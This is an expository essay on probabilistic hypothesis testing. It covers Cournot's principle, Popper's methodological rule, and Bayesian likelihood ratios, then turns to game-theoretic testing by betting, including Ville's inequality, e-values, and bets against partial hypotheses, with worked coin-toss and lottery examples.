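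Another of their examples tests a partial hypothesis. Alice suspects that her former boyfriend Chris is stalking her. On each of ten nights, she and her partner Bob choose a restaurant at random from at least 100, never the same one twice, and Chris turns up on five of the nights. Under the hypothesis that he is not stalking her, the meetings are independent and each has a probability of at most 1/100. Gurevich and Passmore treat an event as negligible only if its probability is below the threshold under every distribution the hypothesis allows, so the test depends on the largest of these probabilities.

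| Test event | Largest probability under the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Chris appears on two or more nights | 1 in 234 |
| Three or more nights | 1 in 8,800 |
| Four or more nights | 1 in 500,000 |
| Five or more nights | 1 in 41 million |

The test event is "two or more nights", but it would change to "three or more" if the threshold required it. This change does no harm, although it may look like choosing the test to suit the result. At a threshold of one in 1,000, "three or more" is the largest event in the table that qualifies, and it happens whenever one of the rarer events does. A critic who chooses among the qualifying events after seeing the result can therefore refute the hypothesis only when "three or more" would have refuted it anyway. The statistician Ronald Fisher's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, relies on this kind of ordering. It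 is harmful to choose the ordering itself after seeing the result, for example by counting only the meetings at Italian restaurants.

Gurevich and Passmore also distance themselves from William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design who used the Caputo case in a book and applied similar reasoning to the origin of life. Their method needs a definite trial, a list of its possible outcomes and a fixed set of distributions, and they argue that the origin of life has none of these in any clear form. Without them, a small probability has no definite hypothesis to refute.

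### Popper's methodological rule

A test event does not logically contradict the hypothesis when it happens, even if someone named it in advance. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, explains that a theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation report contradicts it, and he calls this "a purely logical affair". For example, a report of a black swan contradicts "all swans are white". In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper had already described probability statements as "in principle impervious to strict falsification", so he resorted to a methodological decision to prohibit highly improbable events.

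A defender of Cournot's principle can accept that it is a rule of method. In the earlier example of 10,000 tosses, a result of 5,400 heads contradicts the fair-coin hypothesis only when the hypothesis is combined with the prediction derived from it. Scientists also make decisions when they test non-probabilistic theories, such as whether to trust a report of a black swan. Popper separates falsifiability from the question of which results scientists would accept as falsifications.

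However, if the report of the black swan is correct, not all swans are white, whereas the coin may still be fair even if the report of 5,400 heads is correct. "Refuted" therefore cannot mean "proved false" when applied to a probabilistic hypothesis. Someone who applies the rule may reject a true hypothesis without any mistake in observation or reasoning, and the threshold only limits the probability of doing so.

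Popper later considered a "quasi-Cournot" version of the rule that covers only events of probability zero. This version needs no threshold, but it has almost no practical use. For example, the share of heads in an infinite series of fair tosses has probability zero of failing to converge to one half, but nobody can observe an infinite series. Of the three partial hypotheses introduced earlier, this version could refute only B on a finite record. Galvan makes a related point about limit theorems in his paper on the Born rule. A theorem about what happens as the number of trials grows without limit does not establish how many trials are enough. For that we need a bound for a finite number of trials and a rule about small positive probabilities.

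Restricting the principle to probability zero doesn't avoid the lottery paradox. Every infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability zero, yet one of them would have to occur. So even this version needs someone to single out the event in advance.

### Where to put the threshold

If small positive probabilities count, someone has to decide how small is small enough. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the level for moral certainty. Borel thought some cases left no room for doubt, such as a typist who knows no German reproducing the complete works of Goethe by typing at random, but he acknowledged many intermediate cases. Gurevich and Passmore assume that each field has an agreed threshold. They compare this with the standards of proof in court, where "beyond a reasonable doubt" is stricter than "preponderance of evidence". The imaginary questioner in their paper complains of an "annoying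 freedom" in the choice of threshold, language and test event. They reply that theorists cannot remove this freedom, and that only experience and standardization can reduce it.

Galvan points out that defining the threshold by frequency would be circular, because we need Cournot's principle to derive the connection between probability and frequency. One such definition would count an event as empirically certain if it fails on average once in a million trials.

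The choice of threshold is meaningful even though no threshold is natural. A threshold of one in 1,000 limits the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis to one in 1,000, and a person can choose the threshold according to how serious that mistake would be. With enough data, the choice also has less effect on predictions about frequency, as the comparison of Borel's levels showed. But the same record may refute a hypothesis at one threshold and not at another, so a verdict is incomplete without its threshold.

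Some conclusions hold whatever the exact threshold. Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, derives one by using the principle as a criterion for which distribution belongs to an experiment. In classical probability, people calculated probabilities by counting equally likely cases, so a description of the experiment also determined its distribution. They could use the same count to derive the rule for multiplying the probabilities of independent trials. In the modern theory, a distribution is a separate mathematical object, so a further rule must connect it to an experiment.

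In Galvan's version, a distribution *P* governs an experiment if there is some level δ below 1 such that every event with probability at least δ is practically certain. The same must hold for a compound experiment made of any number of repetitions, with the probabilities multiplied as for independent trials. To test whether an event is practically certain, an observer selects it, runs a long series of trials and checks whether its frequency is very close to 1. "Very close" is vague, but Galvan's argument relies only on the fact that two mutually exclusive events cannot both be practically certain.

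He then proves that at most one distribution can govern an experiment. Suppose two distributions govern it, and they give some event the probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. By Bernoulli's theorem, for large enough *n*, the event's frequency is practically certain to be between 0.25 and 0.35 under the first distribution and between 0.45 and 0.55 under the second. The frequency cannot be in both ranges, so at least one of the distributions does not govern the experiment.

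The proof handles vagueness well, but the criterion is narrower than the strong form of Cournot's principle. It defines practical certainty through repeated trials, so it cannot apply to a single history such as that of the Dow Jones index. Galvan also concedes that requiring the condition for every *n* is an idealization, because real trials may not be perfectly independent. He leaves open whether some experiments have no governing distribution at all. A partial hypothesis may be the best description available for such experiments, but his uniqueness result does not extend to partial hypotheses, because different ones can be true together.

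Galvan relates the principle to typicality, a notion common in the foundations of physics. An event is typical if its probability is close to 1. The mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein and colleagues have used the idea in Boltzmann's statistical mechanics and in Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum mechanics in which particles follow definite trajectories. Inferring that an event will happen because it is typical is an application of Cournot's principle, so here too the event must be singled out in advance or independently of the outcome.

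In the earlier paper, Galvan notes that the principle does not use the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up, and credits Goldstein with the same observation about typicality. This is useful for partial hypotheses. Their upper expectations do not add in that way, but we can still check whether an event's largest probability under the hypothesis is very small.

### Improbability without a rival

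Bayesian statisticians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses as well as to observations, object that an event's improbability under one hypothesis means little until we compare it with the event's probability under a rival. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis against another after an observation are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If an event has probability one in a million under a hypothesis and one in a billion under its only rival, observing the event multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis by 1,000.

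Donna's win shows the difference between the two approaches. With three of 10 million tickets, her chance in a fair draw is 3 × 10⁻⁷. If someone had named her beforehand, we would reject the hypothesis of a fair draw at a threshold of 10⁻⁶. A Bayesian would also ask how likely John was to rig the draw for her. If he did, she was certain to win, so her win multiplies the odds on rigging by about 3.3 million. A prior probability of rigging of one in 10,000 gives odds of about 333 to 1 that he rigged it, while a prior of one in a billion still leaves odds of about 300 to 1 that the draw was fair.

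The comparison also explains why nobody would have been suspicious if a stranger with three tickets had won. The obvious rival hypothesis is that John rigged the draw for someone he picked at random from the 4 million ticket owners. This gives the stranger a chance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, slightly less than in a fair draw, so the win is no evidence of rigging. On this account, Donna's win is suspicious because a plausible rival hypothesis makes it likely. That seems a better explanation than the length of a formula, and it may explain why Gurevich and Passmore put John's relatives and friends into their language.

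Part of the reply is that every test event has an implicit rival hypothesis. Shafer shows this for betting tests in general. For an event *E* with probability α under the hypothesis being tested, we can construct the rival by keeping only the outcomes in *E* and dividing their probabilities by α, so that they sum to 1 again. Each outcome in *E* is then 1/α times as probable under the rival as under the original hypothesis. If *E* has probability one in a million and happens, the observed outcome is a million times as probable under the rival.

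A Bayesian can fairly answer that the rival may be absurd and deserve a very low prior probability, so refuting one hypothesis does not by itself justify belief in another. But a comparison of rivals ranks only the hypotheses that someone has thought to include. Suppose the list contains two hypotheses, both with independent tosses, one with a 0.5 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. The coin then alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 100 tosses. The record favours the fair coin by about 7.7 to 1. Yet the event "no two neighbouring tosses agree" has probability 2⁻⁹⁹ under the fair-coin hypothesis, and if someone had named it in advance, the record would refute both hypotheses at any reasonable threshold.

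Partial hypotheses create a further difficulty for the Bayesian calculation, which requires a single probability for the observation under each hypothesis. Under A, the probability of twenty 1s in a row can be anything from 0 to 0.4²⁰. Averaging over the distributions in A would give a single number, but it would also turn A into a complete hypothesis. We can still compare A with a rival by using the upper limit. If the rival gives each 1 an independent chance of 0.9, the run is at least 11 million times as probable under the rival as under any distribution in A, so no prior over those distributions can bring the ratio below 11 million.

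## Refutation by betting against a complete hypothesis

If a bettor grows rich by betting at the prices a hypothesis implies, that is some evidence against the hypothesis. Game-theoretic probability is a way of testing hypotheses based on this idea. The test is simplest for a complete hypothesis because every ticket has a single price.

### The testing protocol

*Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) describes the test as a game with three imaginary players. Forecaster supplies the probabilities, Sceptic bets against them, and Reality decides what happens. Sceptic starts with a capital of 1 in play money, and each round has four steps.

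1. Forecaster announces a probability distribution for the next outcome.
2. Sceptic chooses a payoff, which is a non-negative number for each possible outcome. Its expected value under Forecaster's distribution must be 1.
3. Reality announces the outcome.
4. Sceptic multiplies the capital by the number chosen for that outcome.

The condition on the expected value makes the bet fair under Forecaster's probabilities. Because the payoff is never negative, Sceptic can lose at most the initial unit. A payoff of 1 on every outcome leaves the capital unchanged, so Sceptic can always choose not to bet in a round.

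For a toss of a fair coin, the payoffs on heads and tails must average 1. A Sceptic who picks 1.2 and 0.8 bets a fifth of the capital on heads. After two heads and a tail, a starting capital of 1 becomes 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.152. Picking 2 and 0 bets all the capital on heads, so the first tail leaves nothing to bet with and ends the test.

A complete hypothesis acts as a strategy for Forecaster because it gives a distribution for the next outcome after every history. The protocol still needs a rule for interpreting Sceptic's winnings. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, proposes that successful bets discredit the forecasts to the extent that the final capital is large, provided that Sceptic began with one unit and never risked more. Like Cournot's principle, this rule connects probabilities to the world and doesn't follow from the axioms of probability.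 Shafer also doesn't derive it from a view about what probabilities are. The bets test only whether the forecasts are good, given the tester's knowledge and skill.

### Ville's inequality

Sceptic can get rich by luck even if the outcomes follow the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the probability that Sceptic's capital ever reaches *c* in that case is at most 1/*c*.

To prove it, suppose that Sceptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches *c*. Each payoff has an expected value of 1 given everything that happened before, so the expected capital after *n* rounds is still 1. The capital is at least *c* on the histories where it has reached *c*, and at least 0 on all the others. The expected capital is therefore at least *c* times the probability of having reached *c*, so that probability is at most 1/*c*. This holds for every *n*, so it also holds for a game without end. Continuing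 to bet after reaching *c* does not change which histories reach it, so the bound also holds if Sceptic does not stop.

Sometimes the bound is exact. A Sceptic who puts everything on heads at every toss of a fair coin reaches 8 with probability exactly 1/8. For most strategies the true probability is lower, and de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference. They keep the quantities that the proof above throws away:

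1 = *cp* + *V* + *D* + *R*

Here *p* is the probability of reaching *c* within *n* rounds. *V* is the expected overshoot, the amount by which the capital exceeds *c* when it first reaches it. *D* is the expected loss, before the capital reaches *c*, from payoffs whose expected value is below 1. *R* is the part of the expected capital that comes from histories in which Sceptic has not reached *c*. The protocol above excludes payoffs with expected value below 1, but a test can allow them. The capital is then a test supermartingale, a process that starts at 1 and whose expected value under the hypothesis never grows from one round to the next.

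In the one-round example, the capital becomes 4 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.6. For *c* = 3, the four terms are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of reaching 3 by 1/3, but the true probability is 0.1.

A statistician who can calculate these terms can use a lower threshold without raising the rate of false rejections. For instance, if Sceptic never lets the capital fall below 1/2, the chance that it ever reaches 2 is at most 1/3 instead of 1/2. When Sceptic bets at the odds of a specific rival hypothesis, *R* is also the probability under that rival that the test fails to reach *c* in time.

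Sceptic refutes a hypothesis at level *c* when Sceptic's capital reaches *c*, if Sceptic fixed *c* beforehand. Vovk describes intermediate amounts with a scale borrowed from the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Ville's inequality to the bottom of each range.

| Sceptic's capital | Evidence against the forecasts | Largest chance of ever getting this far if the forecasts are right |
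|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | – |
| 1 to 3.16 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 100% |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial | 32% |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong | 10% |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong | 3.2% |
| Above 100 | Decisive | 1% |

The boundaries are half-powers of ten, so they are conventions, like Borel's levels. "Substantial" seems too strong a word for a result that a bettor might reach by luck almost a third of the time.

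### Sixty heads in 100 tosses

Cournot's test event is a special case of such a bet. If the event has probability α under the hypothesis, Sceptic can buy a payoff of 1/α if it happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value is α × 1/α = 1, as the protocol requires. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, calls this an all-or-nothing bet. It has only two possible results, whereas other payoffs give a graded result. Sceptic has to choose the payoff before Reality moves, so naming the event in advance is no longer a separate requirement.

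Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair, and 100 tosses produce 60 heads. Two bettors each started with one unit of money. The first suspected beforehand that the chance of heads was 0.6 and bet accordingly on every toss, which multiplied their capital by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 on each head and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on each tail. They finished with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 units. The second bet the whole unit on "60 or more heads", which has a probability of 0.0284 for a fair coin, and finished with 1/0.0284, or about 35 units.

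The table shows what each would have had after other results. The last column gives the reciprocal of the p-value (here the probability of getting at least that many heads with a fair coin).

| Heads | Steady bettor | Event bettor | 1/p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 59 | 5.0 | 0 | 23 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 65 | 57 | 35 | 570 |
| 70 | 432 | 35 | 25,000 |

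Both bettors put up one unit but took different risks. With 59 heads, the event bettor would have lost everything, while the steady bettor would have had 5 units. If the coin is fair, the event bettor loses the whole unit in 97% of series. Even if the chance of heads is 0.6, this happens in about 46% of them. The steady bettor loses money on any result of 55 heads or fewer, but the loss grows gradually as the number of heads falls. On a result like 70 heads, the steady bettor ends with much more than the event bettor.

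If the event bettor chose "60 or more" before the tosses, the capital of 35 is genuine, and by Shafer's rule it is stronger evidence than the steady bettor's 7.5. The reciprocal of the p-value is also 35 here, but an analyst who calculates a p-value afterwards chooses the event to fit the result, and would have used "65 or more" for 65 heads and "59 or more" for 59. The last column is therefore the record of a bettor who always knew the result before betting. Shafer says that pretending to have had this knowledge would be cheating.

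A ticket that pays the reciprocal of the p-value, whatever the number of heads, has an expected value of about 33 under the fair-coin hypothesis. Sceptic's single unit would therefore buy only about a thirty-third of the ticket, and that share would pay about 1.06 on 60 heads.

The steady bettor's 7.5 also depends on a choice made in advance. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, 0.6 happens to be the best constant chance to bet on. Betting on 0.55 would have left the bettor with 4.5, and betting on 0.7 would have lost money, leaving 0.78.

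Of the legitimate ways to turn a p-value *p* into a capital, Shafer prefers 1/√*p* − 1, which has an expected value of 1 if *p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as it ideally is under a true hypothesis. For 60 heads, it gives 4.9. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, compares it with a rule of thumb from Jeffreys that equates a p-value of 5% with a capital of 3.16 and one of 1% with a capital of 10. Shafer's rule gives 3.47 and 9. Conversely, the reciprocal of the capital is a valid p-value, but each conversion loses information. Vovk converts a p-value of 0.5% into a capital of 13.1 and then back into a p-value of 7.6%, which most journals would not count as significant.

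The steady bettor's payoffs follow a general rule. If Sceptic suspects a particular rival distribution, he can set the payoff on each outcome equal to the likelihood ratio of the rival to the hypothesis. Of all permitted payoffs, this has the largest expected logarithm under the rival. Successive payoffs multiply, so the sum of their logarithms determines how fast the capital grows. Shafer takes this argument from John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

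Maximizing the expected capital itself would be a poor plan. Under the rival chance of 0.6, it would lead Sceptic to put everything on 100 heads in a row, because the ratio is largest for that record. The bet would pay 2¹⁰⁰, but it would succeed with probability less than 10⁻²² even if the rival is right.

### Stopping and continuing at will

In the 1930s Joseph Rhine's laboratory tested subjects for extrasensory perception. The experimenters stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked statistically significant, then combined the results. This practice overstates the evidence when it is measured by an ordinary p-value, which assumes a fixed plan for collecting data. The practice is valid in a betting test because Ville's inequality covers the whole course of the game.

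Shafer distinguishes this kind of optional stopping, which only cuts a planned study short, from optional continuation, where researchers look at their first results and then decide whether to collect more data, perhaps through an experiment that nobody had thought of at the start. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the example of a clinical trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more patients. The standard methods for combining p-values are then invalid, because they require that the second group would have been tested regardless of the first group's results.

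In a variation on the example, the boss intends to pay for more patients, but hears the exact p-value and changes his mind. The trial ends at 50 patients, as originally planned, but the p-value is still invalid because the trial would have continued if the first results had been different. If Sceptic had bet on the first trial, there would be no need to know what the boss might have done. The capital from that trial becomes the stake for the next one, if there is one. Any payoff Sceptic then chooses has an expected value of 1 given the results so far, so the final capital is still a valid measure of the evidence against the hypothesis.

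This freedom does not allow a bettor to hide losses. Suppose a scientist tests 20 chemicals for some effect, bets a new unit on a 5% event each time, and wins only on the last. She has spent 20 units to collect 20, so her score is 1. Shafer points out that more moderate bets could have done better if the early results were encouraging. If she had started with a single unit, reinvested it, and multiplied it by 1.2 each time, she would have ended with about 38.

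Shafer also insists that a bettor who stops must report the final capital, not the highest level it reached. If Sceptic's capital climbs to 40 and then falls to 2, Sceptic must report 2. By Ville's inequality, the reciprocal of the peak, 1/40, is still a valid p-value, but as the coin example showed, a p-value of 1/40 is weaker evidence than a capital of 40.

If Sceptic fixes 40 as the target in advance, then "the capital reaches 40" is a test event of probability at most 1/40 under the hypothesis. Its occurrence therefore refutes the hypothesis at level 40, even if Sceptic later loses the money.

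### The prequential principle

The protocol contains no information about what Forecaster would have announced if earlier outcomes had been different. In the 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid argued that nobody needs this information. Under his prequential principle, we should judge a distribution's success at forecasting only by the actual outcomes and the forecasts it gave for them along the way.

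For example, one hypothesis is that a coin is always fair. Another is that the coin is fair until it lands heads ten times in a row, after which the chance of heads is 0.9. If a record contains no run of ten heads, both hypotheses gave the same forecast before every toss. Any series of bets then produces the same capital against either hypothesis, so the record can't refute one without refuting the other.

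The principle also lets us test a forecaster who has no distribution over whole sequences, because Sceptic can bet on each forecast as it is announced. A weather forecaster may announce the chance of rain one day and a distribution for the temperature the next, using maps, experience and software that is still under development. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *Probability and Finance as a Game*, argue that it makes no sense to treat these forecasts as conditional probabilities from a distribution that existed at the outset.

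Shafer says some statisticians found Dawid's idea confusing because they wanted to know which distribution was being tested. In the game, Sceptic tests only the forecasts that Forecaster announces. But the proof of Ville's inequality above assumed a distribution that governs the outcomes. Without one, the inequality becomes a statement about prices. A bettor who starts with 1/*c* and copies Sceptic's bets is sure to have at least 1 unit if Sceptic's capital reaches *c* and the bettor stops at that point. We need Shafer's rule to conclude that Sceptic's capital is unlikely to reach *c*. Surviving the test also does not prove that Forecaster knows anything, because one can construct forecasts solely to defeat Sceptic.

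### From Ville to *Testing by betting*

Ville introduced martingales, which represent a bettor's capital in a fair game, into probability theory in his 1939 book *Étude critique de la notion de collectif*. More than sixty years later, Shafer and Vovk credited him with the most essential elements of their framework. It starts from the prices a theory sets for Sceptic's bets and derives the classical theorems of probability from what Sceptic can achieve by betting at those prices.

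To apply the theorems to the world, they adopted the "hypothesis of the impossibility of a gambling system". Under this hypothesis, no strategy that is certain to avoid bankruptcy has a reasonable chance of making Sceptic rich. They stated a finite version, in which "rich" means multiplying the initial capital by a large factor, and an infinite version, in which it means becoming infinitely rich.

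In the infinite version, Sceptic discredits the forecasts if the capital tends to infinity. The steady bettor does this against the fair coin if the share of heads settles at any value above about 0.55. At a share of 0.6, the capital doubles roughly every 34 tosses. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital tends to infinity under a true hypothesis is at most 1/*c* for every *c*, so it must be zero. The infinite version therefore matches Popper's restriction of Cournot's principle to events of probability zero. Vovk notes that the infinite version is not applicable in practice, a drawback it shares with Popper's restriction. Its value is mathematical, because it leads to the strong law of large numbers, while the finite version leads to the weak law and the central limit theorem.

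In their second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), Shafer and Vovk called their hypothesis the game-theoretic version of Cournot's principle. In *Testing by betting*, presented to the Royal Statistical Society in September 2020, Shafer recommended that scientists report the result of a bet against a hypothesis instead of a p-value, because most readers understand bets better. At about the same time, other statisticians began to study the same payoffs under the name e-variables. An e-variable for a complete hypothesis is a non-negative payoff with an expected value of at most 1, and its observed value is an e-value.

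### Whether capital measures evidence

Shafer measures the strength of the evidence by the factor by which Sceptic multiplies the stake. He suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The difficulty is that different bettors get different factors from the same data. In the coin example, the event bettor multiplies the stake by 35 and the steady bettor by 7.5. A more cautious bettor might divide the unit stake equally among all chances of heads from 0 to 1, to prepare for any bias. With 60 heads, this bettor finishes with 0.91, which is no evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

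Shafer accepted this freedom, calling the choice of a rule for converting p-values "fundamentally arbitrary". *There are natural scores* (2021), a published comment on his paper, argues instead that a study's purpose, such as measuring information or making a decision, can justify some scores over others. One such score is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, which is also a legitimate payoff in Shafer's system and gives 3.6 for 60 heads. The comment also calls for real examples in which the model's assumptions are themselves uncertain, as they usually are in research.

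Vovk thinks that p-values and betting scores should complement each other. He sees both as generalizations of Cournot's principle, and he points out that the best p-value sometimes doesn't depend on the rival hypothesis. For the coin, the p-value based on the number of heads is the most powerful choice against every bias towards heads, while the best bet depends on whether the probability of heads is 0.55, 0.6 or 0.7. Betting scores have a compensating advantage, because their average is always a valid score. A bettor who could not choose among those three values could have split the unit equally among the three bets and finished with 4.3.

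Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with three other measures on 21 criteria taken from different schools of statistics. The table gives five of their verdicts. A Bayes factor extends the likelihood ratio to hypotheses that may contain many distributions by averaging the likelihood over each hypothesis, weighted by a prior.

| Criterion | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor (personal priors) | e-value |
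|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a hypothesis without a stated rival | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limits the rate of false rejections | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lets earlier results decide whether to run another study | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applies to sets of distributions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives every analyst the same number | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

For a complete hypothesis, the differences are smaller than the table suggests. A Bayes factor against such a hypothesis is the final capital of a possible bettor, so it does limit false rejections. For instance, the cautious bettor's final capital of 0.91 is the Bayes factor for a uniform prior on the chance of heads. The Bayes factor and the bettor's capital differ when the hypothesis being tested contains many distributions.

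Two of the three authors, Ramdas and Grünwald, helped develop the theory of e-values, and they find that e-values do well. They also warn against treating the list as a scorecard and concede that statisticians agree less on what makes a good e-value than on what makes a good p-value.

Sceptic's capital measures evidence against a hypothesis, not for it. A Sceptic who never bets ends with a capital of 1 even if the hypothesis is wildly wrong, so a low capital does not by itself support the hypothesis. A high capital does not always support a rival hypothesis, either. For example, researchers have shortened the output of random number generators with ordinary compression software such as zip. Shortening a string of supposedly random bits by 20 bits corresponds to a capital of 2²⁰, or about a million, against the hypothesis of fair coin tosses. The result implicitly favours a distribution that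 gives high probability to whatever zip compresses well, but nobody would conclude that this distribution produced the bits.

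## Betting against a set of distributions

Sceptic can bet against a complete hypothesis by choosing any non-negative payoff with an expected value of 1. Under a partial hypothesis, a payoff can have a different expected value for each distribution in the set, so Sceptic may choose a non-negative payoff only if its upper expectation is at most 1. Such a payoff is an e-variable for the partial hypothesis.

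Under this rule, no member of the set makes the bet favourable to Sceptic. Whichever member governs the observations, a single payoff reaches *c* with probability at most 1/*c*, and Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that Sceptic's capital reaches *c* over many rounds. A capital of *c* is therefore evidence against every member of the set.

Test events for partial hypotheses are a special case. If α is the largest probability that any member of the set gives to an event, Sceptic can stake 1 and receive 1/α if the event happens. In the stalking example, the largest probability of "five or more nights" was one in 41 million, so a bet on this event before the first dinner would have multiplied the stake by 41 million.

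A Bayes factor can break the rule. Suppose the chance of a 1 is at most 0.4 on every round under hypothesis A, and 0.6 under a rival. With a uniform prior from 0 to 0.4 for A, the average chance of a 1 in the first round is 0.2. The Bayes factor is then 0.6/0.2 = 3 after a 1 and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after a 0. If the real chance is 0.4, which A permits, the expected Bayes factor is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, so a bettor with this payoff would expect a 50% profit even though A is true.

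### Allowed bets for the three examples

The next outcome, *x*, is 0 or 1. The useful bets against A have the form 1 + *k*(*x* − 0.4), with *k* between 0 and 2.5. For each unit of capital, Sceptic buys *k* tickets on 1 at a price of 0.4 and keeps the rest. If the chance of a 1 is *p*, the expected value is 1 + *k*(*p* − 0.4), which is at most 1 for every *p* up to 0.4. If *k* were above 2.5, Sceptic would spend more than the whole capital and would be in debt after a 0.

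Suppose Sceptic chooses *k* = 5/6 and so spends a third of the capital on tickets in every round. A 1 multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a 0 multiplies it by 2/3, so each 0 cancels one 1. After 60 ones in 100 rounds, the capital is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, which is decisive on Jeffreys's scale. After 48 ones it is only 1.5⁻⁴, or about 0.2, although the share of 1s is still above 0.4. A smaller stake would have left Sceptic with more capital in that case.

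| Ones in 100 rounds | *k* = 1/3 | *k* = 5/6 | Half a unit on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| 48 | 3.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 184 | 3,325 | 1,755 |

The last column is legitimate because an average of e-variables is also an e-variable. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test whether a new option, such as a drug, has any advantage over an existing one. If it has none, then for every threshold, the old option's outcome is no more likely than the new one's to be at or below it. Sceptic can bet a fraction of the capital that the old option's outcome will be at or below a given threshold and the new one's above it. Since nobody knows beforehand which threshold will reveal a difference, Sceptic spreads the stake over many of them.

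Sceptic cannot make money against A with any permitted *k* when 1s are rare. To profit from an excess of 0s, Sceptic would have to buy tickets on 0. But under A a ticket that pays 1 unit on a 0 has an upper expectation of 1, so Sceptic must pay 1 unit for it. After a hundred 0s in a row, Sceptic's capital is therefore at most 1. This is appropriate because A sets only an upper limit on the chance of a 1.

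But that ceiling applies to every round, so a low overall share of 1s does not always protect A. Suppose a 1 appears only in every fifth round. The share is just 0.2, but a Sceptic who expects this pattern can stake everything on 1 in those rounds and bet nothing in the others. After 50 rounds, the capital is 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500.

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*, prove that Sceptic has no better bets on a single round. Their result covers any quantity *x* between 0 and 1 whose mean is at most *m*, including A and, for example, the share of defective items in a batch. Every permitted payoff is at most 1 + *k*(*x* − *m*) for some *k* between 0 and 1/*m*. More generally, they prove that if a hypothesis is defined by finitely many constraints, each requiring some function of the outcome to have an expected value of at most zero, Sceptic's best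 payoffs are 1 plus non-negative multiples of those functions. If the hypothesis holds on each round given the earlier outcomes, Sceptic can multiply such payoffs from round to round, although this may not produce every permitted payoff on the whole record.

Under hypothesis B, the second bit of each pair repeats the first. If we treat each pair as a single outcome, Sceptic can collect at most 1 on 00, because one member of the set makes 00 certain, and the same is true of 11. A mismatched pair has probability zero under every member, so Sceptic can claim any payoff on it for free, even an infinite one. The capital stays at 1 while the pairs match, and the first mismatch refutes B at every level.

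Hypothesis C gives each of the three outcomes 0, 1 and 2 a probability of at least 0.1. The member that determines a bet's upper expectation puts as much probability as possible, 0.8, on the outcome with the largest payment. A payoff is permitted if this upper expectation, which is a tenth of the sum of the three payments plus 0.7 times the largest, is at most 1. Sceptic can collect at most 1.25 on any outcome, and only by collecting nothing on the other two. If Sceptic suspects that 0 never occurs, the best bet pays 10/9 on 1 and on 2 and nothing on 0. If no 0 occurs, betting all the capital this way each round raises it from 1 to more than 100 in 44 rounds.

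Some partial hypotheses permit no useful bet. Suppose someone claims only that a measurement has a mean of zero and sets no limit on its size. Larsson and colleagues show that no permitted payoff can exceed 1, whatever the reading. A large positive reading is no evidence against the claim, because rare negative readings of enormous size could balance it. If the claim also includes an upper limit on the standard deviation, Sceptic can make a useful bet against it.

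### The best bet against a rival

When Sceptic suspects a particular rival distribution, the natural aim is to make capital grow as fast as possible if the rival is right. The growth rate of a payoff is its expected logarithm under the rival. Against a complete hypothesis, the likelihood ratio has the highest growth rate. A partial hypothesis contains many distributions that could be the denominator of this ratio, and most of them give an illegitimate bet. For example, if the rival's chance is 0.6, dividing by the member of A that has a constant chance of 0.2 gives payoffs of 3 and 0.5, the same as the Bayes factor gave above.

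The right denominator is the member closest to the rival. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the rival. For one round with the rival at 0.6 and a member at *p*, it equals

0.6 ln(0.6/*p*) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − *p*)).

This quantity shrinks as *p* rises towards 0.6, so within A it is smallest at *p* = 0.4, where it is about 0.081. The likelihood ratio for that member is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 on a 1 and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 on a 0, which gives the bet with *k* = 5/6. The relative entropy is also the growth rate, so if the rival is right, the capital typically doubles every eight or nine rounds. If the rival were 0.3, it would satisfy A and be its own closest member, so the ratio would always be 1 and Sceptic could do no better than not bet.

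Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, prove that a best payoff exists for any set of distributions and any single rival distribution, with no further conditions. They call it the numeraire e-variable, after the finance term for the unit in which other values are measured. A permitted payoff *X** is the numeraire if, for every other permitted payoff *X*, the expected value of *X*/*X** under the rival is at most 1.

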